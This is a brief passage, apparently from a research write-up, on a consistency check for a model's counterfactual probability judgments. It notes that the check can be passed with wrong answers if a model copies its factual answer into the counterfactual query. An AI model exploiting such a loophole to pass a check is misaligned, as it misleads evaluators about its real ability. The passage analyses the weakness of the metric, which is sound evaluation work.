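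The consistency check also works without an answer key, so it could be useful for cases whose true probabilities are unknown. But a model can pass the check with wrong answers. If it always copies its factual answer to the counterfactual query, all its probabilities are zero, so those for the individual steps are perfectly consistent with the one for the whole chain.
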